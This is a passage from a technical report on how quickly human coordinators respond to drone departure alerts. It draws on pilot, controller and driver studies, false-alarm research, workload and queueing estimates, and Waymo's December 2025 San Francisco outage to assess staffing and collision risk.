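Drivers took longer to respond when they had more time before the car reached its limit (the time budget). In studies that compared a short budget with a long one, the longer budget added 1.35 seconds to the response on average. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found mean take-over times of 1.14 seconds with a three-second budget and 3.04 seconds with a seven-second budget.

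Drivers given a longer time budget take over more slowly but perform better, according to the meta-analysis cited by Liang (2025). They presumably use the extra seconds to check mirrors and choose between braking and steering. An operator that judged its coordinators by speed alone might therefore encourage hasty commands.

Controllers seem to behave the same way. Aveneau and colleagues thought that a controller's timing depended partly on how much warning the alert gave and how the controller perceived the conflict. If the clinic's coordinator believes a gust has pushed the drone out and it will soon return, waiting ten seconds is sensible, but the wait is dangerous if the real cause is a failing motor.

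#### Sound, repetition and busy hands

Drivers responded to a car's take-over request about 1.4 seconds sooner when it used sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, although five or fewer studies supported each comparison. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to their response time. Drivers were a second faster the second time they had to take over, so experiments with repeated take-overs are a poor guide to how quickly someone responds to the first alert in months.

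A difference of 1.4 seconds is large relative to an average of 2.7 seconds. A driver in a simulator faces the screen where the visual request appears, but a departure notice sent by email may stay hidden behind another window until somebody looks for it.

#### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

Carmakers have to plan for drivers who do not respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, 2023) governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed without constant supervision. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the demand began, though after a severe fault it may begin immediately. The car slows down with its hazard lights on and stops unless the driver takes control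 first.

The car must keep driving safely for those ten seconds while the driver gets ready. At 130 kilometres per hour, the maximum speed under the amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the car covers about 360 metres in that time.

UNECE explains that the regulation also requires that on-board displays switch off automatically when the demand begins if the driver is using them for other activities. A phone in the driver's hand stays on, and handheld devices were among the strongest causes of delay in the meta-analysis.

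Ten seconds is more than three times the average of 2.72 seconds, and an earlier review summarised by Zhang and colleagues considered it an adequate time budget. But the drivers with the 60-second countdown would often have taken longer. The regulation can allow for late responses because the car can stop without the driver. A drone operator could cite the regulation to justify ten seconds only if its drone had an equally safe automatic response.

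### The measurements side by side

The studies end their measurements at different points, so the times in the table are not a ranking of the people in them.

| People and task | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots told to climb, Boston (Kuchar and Drumm) | TCAS advisory | Vertical speed has changed by 400 feet per minute | 13% met the TCAS assumption; 63% slower or weaker; 24% went the opposite way |
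| Pilots told to climb, descend or level off, Europe (Michalski and Drozdowski) | TCAS advisory | Fixed check after 8 seconds | 55% following; 31% too weak; 9% no response; 5% other |
| Pilots in European incidents with TCAS alerts only (Aveneau and colleagues) | TCAS advisory | Pilot reacts | Mean about 5 seconds; 19% no response |
| Controllers in European incidents (Aveneau and colleagues) | Conflict alert | First instruction to a pilot | Mean about 10 seconds, some before the alert and some well after; 14% no response |
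| Pilots instructed by those controllers (Aveneau and colleagues) | Controller's instruction | Aircraft starts to manoeuvre | Mean about 10 seconds; nearly all responded |
| Controllers shown a suggested solution in a simulator (FAA) | Text message | Controller accepts the solution | Mean 18 seconds, standard deviation 8.6 |
| Remote pilots in a simulator (Fern and colleagues) | Stages of an eight-stage timeline | Stages of the same timeline | Shorter overall times with advanced displays than with basic ones |
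| Drivers, 520 group averages (Zhang and colleagues) | Request or event on the road | Driver brakes, steers or presses a button | Mean 2.72 seconds; group averages from 0.69 to 19.79 |

### How much of this applies to a drone supervisor

No published study appears to have measured how long people take to respond to UTM departure alerts. Jessen's simulation timed the software that checks new plans, and EASA's five-second limit covers only the provider's delivery of the alert. Any figure for the flight coordinator is therefore inferred from other jobs.

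The five-second response time from TCAS is a poor estimate for a coordinator responding to a departure alert. It applies to a trained pilot at the controls, who has usually had a traffic advisory as a warning and then receives a single instruction to follow at once. The pilot does not have to work out what is happening and has little to decide. A departure alert indicates only that the drone has left its operational intent, so the coordinator has to work out what is happening and decide what to do. Even with their advantages, pilots in Europe did not respond to almost a quarter of the advisories to climb or descend.

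The 2.72 seconds from the driving studies is even less suitable as an estimate of the coordinator's response time. A driver can look up and see a stationary car ahead, and braking is often the right response whatever the cause. The coordinator sees only a symbol outside a line, and needs to know where the drone is before choosing a command, because ordering it to land might be the right choice over a field but disastrous over a motorway.

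Controllers are the best match for a coordinator, since they too watch several aircraft on a screen and have to find their own solution to a conflict. Their averages of 10 seconds to a first instruction and 18 seconds to accept a suggested solution are reasonable starting points for an attentive coordinator. A coordinator could be faster because a drone with simplified controls offers only a few commands, and sending one takes a click instead of an explanation to a pilot over the radio. But controllers have long training and usually know the traffic before the alert comes, so a coordinator could also be slower.

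An operator without data of its own would be prudent to assume an average response time of 10 to 20 seconds, with some responses taking more than half a minute and some alerts getting no response. Even this wide range rules out safety cases that depend on a person reacting in five seconds. The 14 percent non-response rate for controllers is harder to apply to coordinators, because it probably includes alerts that the controllers judged unnecessary. A coordinator might ignore more or fewer alerts, depending on how the operator draws its corridors.

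Operators can narrow the range by testing their own staff. The provider's software already records when it sends an alert, and the control system can record when the coordinator opens it and sends a command. With those three times, an operator can see whether people are slow to notice alerts or slow to decide how to respond. A louder alarm would help people notice alerts, but showing the drone's position, the likely cause and the commands that still work would do more to speed up decisions.

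A stronger claim about response times requires more tests. Suppose an operator wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its coordinators respond correctly to at least 95 percent of alerts within 30 seconds. If the tests are independent, it needs 59 simulated departures, and the coordinators must respond correctly and in time to all of them. If only one response is late, it needs 93 departures in total. To show the same for 99 percent of alerts, it needs 299 departures with no late responses.

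The departures should come unannounced during ordinary shifts, because people who have just practised a take-over respond faster to the next one. Some of the drones should soon recover and others should not, so that the coordinator has to choose. The operator must count each unanswered alert as a failure, even though it has no response time to include in the average.

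## What makes people respond late or not at all

On most shifts, a flight coordinator will see no departure that needs action. Most alerts will involve drones that are about to drift back on course, and a serious failure may affect several drones at once. Long quiet periods, false alerts and simultaneous demands can all push response times well beyond the 10 to 20 seconds an attentive person might need.

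### Long watches and dependable machines

In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial and reported each time it took a double step. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, and roughly a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest prevented it. Cutting a shift from eight hours to four would not, because most of the decline came within the first hour.

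Conformance monitoring takes over this kind of searching, and a loud alarm can alert a coordinator who has stopped looking at the screen. But the coordinator still has to notice anything the monitor does not flag. A coordinator who has not been following the traffic may also need longer to understand an alarm.

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) shows that trained people can easily miss a change that sets off no alarm. Six of Wing's pilots each supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas in two one-hour trials. About 52 minutes into each trial, the experimenters changed the weather report in the corner of one screen to show bad weather. The pilots were supposed to stop further departures, and they knew roughly when to expect a new report. In the first trial, with about 30 drones in the air, four of the six had not stopped departures after about two minutes,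 and three had not after more than five.

This problem is not apparent from the pilots' overall scores. In the first trial, they answered about 93 percent of the questions about the situation correctly, missing eight of 108. But only 12 of the questions depended on having noticed the weather, and the pilots got seven of those wrong.

The weather always changed near the end of the hour, with no early change for comparison, so the result does not show that attention declined over time. Adams and colleagues also say that the briefing before the session influenced the weather results. Five of the six pilots scored better in the second trial, probably because they had learned from the first what to look for. This gives some support for rehearsing rare events, though the second trial used a different kind of bad weather and many more drones.

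Dependable automation can lead people to stop checking it. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people carry out simulated flying tasks while software dealt with engine faults. When the software was equally reliable throughout, participants caught only about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about four-fifths. Participants who only had to monitor the software did not have this problem.

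Over-reliance means checking a machine less than its failures warrant. It is hard to train away because checking less usually does no harm. If the clinic drone's monitor has been right for 1,000 hours, a coordinator who kept comparing the drone with its corridor by eye has gained nothing by it. The habit becomes dangerous if the monitor fails silently, which could happen with an on-board monitor that reports only problems. Regular messages confirming that the monitor is working would help, provided that software checks for them and sounds an alarm if they stop.

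### Fifty false alerts for each real one

False alerts are also a bigger problem when departures are rare. Suppose that once every 1,000 flight hours a drone makes a departure that needs action, and that its monitor gives one false alert every 20 flight hours. In 1,000 hours the coordinator receives 50 false alerts and one real one, so only about 2 percent of alerts are real. With twenty drones in the air, the coordinator receives about one alert an hour, and a real one about once in six eight-hour shifts.

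The monitor in this example already catches every real departure, so only reducing false alerts would help. If a persistence filter or a wider threshold cut false alerts to one every 200 hours, there would be five for each real alert, and 17 percent of alerts would be real. Half of all alerts would be real if the monitor gave one false alert every 1,000 hours.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts that controllers in West African upper airspace received over 11 months and found that 313 were false.

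#### Experiments that found a "cry wolf" effect

People who receive many false alarms may respond more slowly to real ones or ignore them. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A coordinator who did the same with the alerts in the example would act on one in fifty and almost certainly ignore the real one.

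In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a tracking task that resembled flying an aircraft, while an alert helped them watch for conflicts with other traffic. The more prone the alert was to false alarms, the less often the students complied with it and the better they did at the tracking task. They seem to have protected their main task by giving the alert less attention.

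#### Controllers who did not ignore true alerts

*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for the same effect among working controllers. The study analysed radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts, of which 45 percent were false, with rates from 28 to 58 percent between centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded to them later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

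Even where false alerts were most common, about 42 percent of the controllers' alerts were true, compared with 2 percent of the coordinator's in the example. Controllers could also check each alert against the radar, where they were already following the aircraft, while the student pilots had to take attention away from the tracking task to check whether an alert was real.

The field study could also have missed a modest effect. It compared only five facilities, according to *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference paper on the same research. Those facilities presumably differed in traffic and working habits as well as in false alerts, whereas an experiment can change the false-alert rate alone.

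When a conflict was hard to visualise from the aircraft's paths, controllers relied more on the system to warn them but complied less when it did. A flight coordinator may often be in this position, because a departure alert does not give the cause. Wickens and colleagues conclude that conflict alert software needs no substantial change, except perhaps to help with conflicts that are hard to visualise. That conclusion is reasonable for the centres they studied, but it does not justify a drone monitor that gives fifty false alerts for each real one.

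#### Ignored alerts are not always mistakes

The FAA's *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief and may not have needed a response.

*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts in en route airspace were nuisances, as were 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was too low. It based the estimates on how long alerts lasted, how many received a response and when the responses came, so a genuine warning that a controller ignored could count as a nuisance. A drone operator has better data, since the provider's records show whether each drone returned to its volume without help. The operator should use those records to separate real alerts from false ones before judging how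 well its coordinators respond.

### Sounds, levels and displays

An operator with too many false alerts could make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss some real departures. Wickens and Colcombe judged missed conflicts to be worse than false alerts, but the comparison depends on the false-alert rate. When only 2 percent of alerts are real, a modest loss of sensitivity could be worth accepting if it removed most of the false ones.

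Graded alerts might avoid this choice, but the evidence is disappointing. The system gives a mild alert when a conflict is possible and a stronger one when it is likely, so people can save their effort for the stronger one. In a dissertation on the same kind of cockpit display, Colcombe found that graded alerts did not offset the harm from a high false-alarm rate. Wickens and Colcombe left the question open.

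The two works also differ on how false alarms affect other tasks. In the dissertation, more false alarms led to larger tracking errors and poorer memory for other information, while in the 2007 experiment the students' tracking improved. Perhaps false alarms disrupt other work when people stop to check them but not when people ignore them. Neither response is good for a coordinator, who has other drones to watch but must also catch a real departure.

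Sound gets attention quickly, which is why drivers responded faster to a car that beeped. Colcombe found that sound does this at the expense of the task already under way. An operator should therefore use sound for deviations that need action soon and show the rest silently. Different alarms also need different sounds. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* warns that if false conflict alerts share a sound with other alarms, controllers may start ignoring the reliable alarms too.

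Putting alerts on the main map, as in NASA's tests of remote pilots, is the best-supported change to the display. If the map also shows the drone's recent track, the coordinator can see in a second or two whether it is already returning. This provides some of the independent evidence that controllers get from radar. The operator should list alerts by how soon each drone could reach other traffic.

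### How many drones can one person supervise?

US rules for small drones require a waiver for one person to operate several at once, according to ASSURE (2021), a university research alliance funded by the FAA. Researchers have been trying for years to find how many one person can safely operate. Olsen and Wood proposed a simple estimate called fan-out, which *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes as the time a robot can work alone divided by the time a person must spend on it. In their simulated search task, adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight.

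The fan-out estimate is much larger for delivery drones. If each drone needs two minutes of attention every five hours, the estimate is 300 ÷ 2, or 150 drones per person. That person would be busy every minute of the shift, and no two drones could need help at the same time.

Estimates from people who do the work are far lower. When NASA walked pilots through a set of scenarios, the pilots estimated that they could normally manage 12.8 aircraft on average, with answers from 5 to 20. Because the situations were imagined, these answers show what pilots would accept more than what they could do. A later NASA study had 11 participants each supervise six drones delivering supplies after a simulated hurricane. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018) says that performance has often worsened with more vehicles, but the number a person can handle depends largely on the automation and the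 person's other work.

Flight tests have given each supervisor fewer aircraft to watch than simulations have. Aerospace America reports that researchers at NASA's Langley centre flew five drones at once with each supervisor watching only one, then used simulation to give a supervisor several.

#### Ninety-six drones and normal workload

The trials with Wing's pilots went well beyond these numbers. In the second trial, the pilots supervised about 76 drones on average and at one point 96, up from about 30. Sensors tracked their heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and muscle activity, and software converted the readings into a workload score. The score stayed mostly in the normal range and never reached overload. The pilots felt underloaded, and they clicked on and checked things about 22 percent less often than in the first trial.

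The trials by Adams and colleagues show that one person can watch a large fleet that is working properly, but they did not test alerts that a drone has left its route. The results are too limited to "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse, as the paper claims they do. There were only six pilots, and all of them did the harder trial second, so practice may have hidden an effect of the extra drones. The pilots also had little to do for any single drone. They could stop new departures but, in this experiment, could not order a drone to land, and no drone left its route.

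*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, describes a field study by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised a similar number of vehicles, 100 ground and air robots. In this study, however, the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. The project was developing tactics for robot swarms, so the supervisor probably had far more decisions to make than a delivery pilot.

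A NASA working group also found that the number of aircraft matters less than communication requirements, which changed workload and performance the most, according to the trade news site DRONELIFE (2026). Samantha Emerson, the lead investigator, added that the density of other traffic, the size of the area and the person's role matter too. The Wing pilots normally talk to ground staff but did not have to during the trials, so the trials left out what may be the most demanding part of their work.

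Delivery companies publish little about how many drones each person oversees. Zoldi, in *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, reports that public safety agencies, utilities and other large organisations already run hundreds of drones with central oversight under waivers, but doesn't say how many drones there are per person. The 96 drones tested in the Wing trials were more than the pilots oversaw on ordinary shifts at the time.

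### Waiting for a busy coordinator

A coordinator who responds quickly to one alert may still be late for the next. Suppose a coordinator has 20 drones, each drone produces 0.2 alerts an hour counting all kinds of alert, and each alert takes two minutes to deal with. Four alerts then arrive each hour and take up eight minutes. If they arrive independently, the chance that at least one other alert came in the two minutes before a new one is

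1 − e^(−4 × 2/60) ≈ 12 percent

The coordinator is therefore already busy when about one alert in eight arrives. The exact figure is slightly higher, 13 percent, because an earlier alert may have had to wait. The next table uses the exact figures to show what happens as the fleet grows.

| Drones per coordinator | Alerts per hour | Alerts that find the coordinator busy | Average wait for those alerts |
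|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 13% | 69 seconds |
| 40 | 8 | 27% | 82 seconds |
| 60 | 12 | 40% | 100 seconds |
| 100 | 20 | 67% | 3 minutes |
| 140 | 28 | 93% | 15 minutes |

At 150 drones, the number based on fan-out, the backlog of alerts grows without limit. Even with 20 drones, alerts that have to queue wait 69 seconds on average, and a drone flying at 16 metres per second covers 1.1 kilometres in that time. The coordinator's response time is added to this wait. If a log starts timing when the coordinator opens the alert, it doesn't include the wait before that.

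Sharing the work reduces waiting. If two coordinators watch 40 drones together and whoever is free takes the next alert, only about 3 percent of alerts have to wait, with no more staff per drone. However, each coordinator must be ready to deal with drones the other has been watching, and may need longer to understand the situation.

#### When one cause affects every drone

All of these figures assume that alerts are independent, but many causes of departures affect several aircraft at once. A gust front can push every drone in a district off course, and a sudden closure of airspace can force many to reroute, as in the NASA simulation *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*.

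If satellite navigation fails over the whole area, all 20 drones may produce an alert within the same minute. Handling them at two minutes each takes the coordinator 40 minutes, so the average alert waits 19 minutes and the last waits 38. Under NASA's 30-second time-out, all 20 flights would run out of time before the coordinator had finished with the first alert.

The average alert rate does not reveal this danger. One such outage in 1,000 hours of operation would add 20 alerts to the 4,000 the fleet already produces, an increase of half a percent. A fleet operator that based its staffing on the average would see no reason to change it.

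People also find it harder to think about several problems at once. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), people recruited online watched simulated missions with several drones and rated their workload on a standard scale. The median was 66 to 73 in the simpler scenarios and 85 to 86 when several events happened together. The participants were not trained pilots, and the harder scenarios differed in more than timing because at least one drone also responded wrongly. Still, the result suggests that each alert would take longer than the assumed two minutes in an outage.

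### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a surge of this kind on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait at the junction for the answer.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the outage also caused "a concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation and a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. In a larger fleet, hundreds of cars waiting for the same few people can block a city's streets.

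Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that the first signals failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable problems with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to move the rest.

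Dark signals may not have caused all of these stops, since the count may include cars stuck in congestion or behind other vehicles. The SFCTA, the county transportation authority, described the event as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to count each stop as a different car.

#### The city's account

The delays also affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the same regulator, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked fire crews and public transport.

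The surge also overwhelmed Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. In June 2025, dispatchers had already made five calls to the line without getting an effective response.

Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended passenger service, presumably because cars still had to get through the same dark junctions to park or return to a depot. The city acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage in its records. It also says that staff were too busy to report every incident, so 42 is probably an undercount.

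Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. However, the software's rule for requesting help created the demand that managers failed to handle. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, noted that some cars were blocking others. Staff might have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Delays can also spread, because a car waiting for an answer holds up others, which then need help too.

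Operators would have less time to respond to a drone fleet than to Waymo's cars, which were standing still while they waited. A drone that has left its volume keeps moving or uses up its battery hovering.

### Preparing for a surge

After the outage, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It also let staff mark a region as having a blackout so that cars there ask for help less often. According to the SFCTA, the company told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had also created a triage system. Waymo's filing doesn't measure how well the changes work, but marking a region addresses the right problem because it replaces hundreds of separate questions with one decision.

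A drone operator could detect a shared cause in the same way. In the example with 20 drones and four independent alerts an hour, three or more alerts would arrive in the same minute only about once in 350 hours, so such a cluster is good evidence of a common cause. The software could group the alerts into one message, such as "navigation lost, 20 drones", and the coordinator could make one decision for all of them. This works only if the operator has prepared a command that is safe for the whole group, since 20 drones told to return at the same time may all arrive at the same depot.

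Staffing is harder to judge from outside. Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars as of 17 February 2026, or roughly 43 cars per person. The number of cars on the road per person is lower, since some are always parked. At the March hearing, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or say when it would add capacity.

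Even with the ratio, nobody outside a company could do the queue calculation without the rate of requests, which companies also keep private. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies the office asked refused to say how often their remote staff intervene.

California has responded with new rules that require companies to answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A bill before the state legislature proposed requiring at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles, or about 1,000 people on duty for 3,000 cars.

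A time limit is the better kind of rule because it applies to the delay itself and lets companies comply by reducing requests as well as by hiring. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) for backup remote operations that could take over in a catastrophic failure. Extra people on call would shorten the queue only after they had arrived and understood the situation.

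Solving the problem with staff alone would be very expensive for drone operators. If five coordinators covered the 20 drones and spent two minutes on each alert, the last alert in a navigation outage would still wait six minutes. To open every alert within 30 seconds, the operator would need 20 coordinators, one for each drone.

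## Whether an alert arrives in time to prevent harm

An alert prevents harm only if the coordinator's command reaches the drone before the drone reaches something it can hit. The drone keeps moving while the provider delivers the alert, the coordinator opens it and decides what to do, and the command travels back, so a coordinator who opens every alert within 30 seconds can still be too late.

### The time budget

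The delays follow one another, so they add up. The distance a drone travels beyond its boundary is

distance = outward speed × (detection + notification + human response + command link + manoeuvre)

Outward speed is the part of the drone's speed that carries it directly away from the boundary. Suppose a drone flies straight out at 15 metres per second and everything except the human response takes 10 seconds. If the coordinator responds in 5 seconds, the drone gets 225 metres beyond the boundary. That distance grows to 375 metres if the response takes 15 seconds, and to 1,050 metres if it takes 60 seconds.

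Documented values lead to similar distances.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 s | NASA's limit for service providers |
| Notification | 5 s | EASA's limit, for 99% of alerts |
| Human response | 10, 18 or 34 s | Two averages for air traffic controllers, and a slow response (one in twenty takes longer) |
| Command link | 1 s | Assumed |
| Manoeuvre | 3 s | Braking from 15 m/s |

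The last figure comes from the drones that Evans and colleagues simulated, which cruised at 15 metres per second and could change speed by at most 2.5 metres per second each second. Such a drone needs six seconds and 45 metres to stop. At cruising speed it would cover that distance in three seconds, so braking counts as three seconds in the budget. The steps other than the human response again add up to ten seconds.

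That total is optimistic if the radio link is poor. *Analysis of UTM Tracking Performance for Conformance Monitoring* lists communication delays, gaps in coverage and the drone's reporting rate among the limitations on monitoring.

| Outward speed | 10-second response | 18-second response | 34-second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s (slow drift) | 20 m | 28 m | 44 m |
| 4 m/s (strong gust) | 80 m | 112 m | 176 m |
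| 15 m/s (wrong turn) | 300 m | 420 m | 660 m |

The distances for slower departures are slightly too high, since a slower drone stops sooner.

Neighbouring volumes are often much closer than this, since the ASTM standard requires no gap. In the 2024 sample layouts by Xue and colleagues, the gaps were only 30 or 152 metres wide. A drone flying straight out at 15 metres per second crosses the wider gap in ten seconds, and the other steps take at least that long, leaving the coordinator no time to respond. In the simulations by Evans and colleagues, volumes were 42.5 metres wide on average, so a drone that got 300 metres out could have crossed seven side by side.

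But a drone that enters a neighbour's volume rarely collides with the neighbour's drone. Suppose the neighbour's drone takes 30 seconds to fly through its volume, and the stray drone crosses its path at a right angle, at the same height and speed, at a random moment in those 30 seconds. They pass within 3 metres of each other only if they reach the crossing point within about 0.28 seconds of each other, which has about a 2 percent chance of happening.

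A falling drone leaves far less time. Without air resistance, an object would fall 122 metres (400 feet) in five seconds and 46 metres (150 feet) in three. If air resistance limited the drone to 20 metres per second, the fall from 122 metres would last about seven and a half seconds. EASA allows up to five seconds just to deliver the alert, so an alert to a human operator cannot protect someone standing below.

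### Which departures an operator can correct

A coordinator's command does not help, even if sent in time, when the drone cannot carry it out. Ancel et al. (2024) describe a NASA framework with separate plans for loss of navigation, loss of the command link, loss of control and flying too close to an obstacle. Departures from an operational intent can be similarly divided into cases where the drone's own operator can help and cases where only others can.

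| Cause | What the drone's operator can do | Who else can use the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wind drift | Correct the course or speed, usually with time to spare | Neighbours, if the drift continues |
| Wrong route | Stop the drone or send a new route, if there is time | Neighbours ahead of the drone |
| Lost command link | Nothing until the link returns | Neighbours along the drone's contingency route |
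| Navigation failure | Order a landing, if the drone can land without a position fix | Neighbours over a wide area |
| Loss of control | Usually nothing | Neighbours, if the drone is still flying |

#### Wind drift

Wind drift is well suited to an alert because it develops slowly, but it can still be dangerous. *Simulation Studies of 4D Volume-based Pre-departure Strategic Deconfliction under Wind Uncertainty* (Pradeep, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations of 1,000 deliveries at a time from two depots in the San Francisco area. The software deconflicted the flights before departure assuming no wind, then added winds of up to 3 metres per second. The drones' routes crossed at either two or sixteen points, and the airspace volumes were 100 or 200 metres wide.

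When the drones kept a constant airspeed of 20 metres per second, the estimated risk was around one collision per 1,000 flights in some cases. Longer volumes did not always reduce this risk. The wind changed the drones' speed over the ground, so they reached the crossing points at the wrong times. When the drones instead held their ground speed within 5 percent of the planned value, none came within 50 feet (15 metres) of another.

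The collision figure is rough because Pradeep and colleagues assumed that one near miss in ten would be a collision and ran each combination of conditions once. A rate of one in 1,000 therefore rests on about ten near misses in a single run. The cause of the near misses is clear enough, though, and an alert could address it. A headwind of 3 metres per second slows such a drone to 17 metres per second, so it reaches a crossing point five kilometres away 44 seconds late. During a 28-second delay from detection to correction, it falls only another 84 metres behind, so the coordinator could still speed it up or hold it before the crossing.

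This works only if the monitor detects the delay early. If the volumes have no time buffer, the first alert comes when a volume closes with the slow drone still inside it, which is after 30 seconds for a 30-second volume and after two minutes for a 120-second volume. Pradeep and colleagues recommend adding CMSA or another service to strategic deconfliction, but they did not simulate any alerts. Their results show that planning alone can fail in a light wind, and that holding a steady ground speed prevents the problem without anyone having to respond.

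#### Failures that the operator cannot correct

If someone has loaded the wrong route, the drone obeys commands but may leave its volume at full speed. The coordinator then faces the longest distances in the table, even though one command can correct the problem.

If the link is lost, the coordinator cannot send that command. The alert is still useful because the coordinator can declare a contingency and the provider can tell neighbours which contingency route the drone should follow. A navigation failure is harder to handle because the provider may miss the deviation or warn neighbours about the wrong airspace.

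A drone that has lost control may fall within seconds, too quickly for anyone in the air or on the ground to use an alert. It may instead fly on until its battery is empty. Its own operator can then do little, but operators of nearby drones may have several minutes to move them away.

### When the other operator has to act

When a drone loses its link or flies on out of control, the alert is therefore most useful to the operator of another drone in its path. That operator's drone still works, and moving one of the two is enough to prevent a collision.

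Suppose the clinic drone stops responding and flies at 15 metres per second towards the roof inspection, 450 metres away. It will arrive in 30 seconds. Under NASA's limits, the inspection firm's provider learns of the departure within three seconds. If the provider takes another five seconds to alert the firm and the command link takes one, 21 seconds remain. An inspection drone that starts from a hover, with the acceleration that Evans and colleagues assumed, needs a little over six seconds to move 50 metres aside. The person therefore has just under 15 seconds to respond, so a 10-second response is fast enough but an 18-second one is too slow.

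The firm also has to know which way to move its drone, and it cannot tell that from a wide off-nominal volume. The firm can avoid this choice by landing the drone, but only if there is somewhere safe to land and the drone can get down in time.

Field experience offers only indirect support. In its UTM Field Test, the FAA found that sharing more information improved operators' awareness and their ability to plan or replan flights. But an operator can spend minutes replanning a flight before takeoff, while the inspection firm has seconds to respond to an alert.

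### How much risk is left for the alert to remove

An alert matters less if strategic deconfliction has already prevented nearly every collision. ASTM estimates a 100- to 1,000-fold reduction, which would prevent 99 to 99.9 percent of collisions. ASTM notes that the analysis covers only strategic deconfliction and is not a full safety case for any operator.

The supporting analysis seems to give a slightly lower figure. In *Foundational Simulation Modules for Future CMSA Safety Benefit Assessments*, de Alvear Cárdenas, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that it shows a reduction of 97.9 percent, or a factor of about 48, and compare this with the 99 percent that Evans and colleagues found. On these figures, CMSA could prevent at most another 2.1 percent or 1 percent of the original collisions. De Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues also report that the industry disagrees on whether the evidence of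 a benefit justifies the cost and complexity of the service.

Those small percentages may understate CMSA's importance. They are shares of the risk before deconfliction, and together they make up all the collision risk that remains. Whether that remaining risk is acceptable depends on how high the initial risk was.

*Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) uses a target of one collision per ten million flight hours. In its main example, the rate without deconfliction is one per 10,000 flight hours, so meeting the target would require a thousandfold reduction, the largest in ASTM's range.

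| Reduction from deconfliction | Remaining collisions per flight hour | Share of these that alerts must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 48-fold | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 95% |
| 100-fold | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 90% |
| 1,000-fold | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | None |

If the rate without deconfliction were one in a million, as it might be in light traffic, a tenfold reduction would be enough, and all three estimates would meet the target without alerts. People who disagree about CMSA may therefore be assuming different amounts of traffic.

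### NASA's studies of CMSA

NASA researchers have tried to estimate the benefit more directly. *Safety Assessment of Conformance Monitoring for Situational Awareness in UTM Operations* (Kuo, Xue and colleagues, 2024) simulates ordinary flights, the paths of Contingent flights and encounters between the two, varying each drone's reported position within its conformance limits. It then calculates the probability of a midair collision per flight hour at different traffic densities and rates of Contingent flights.

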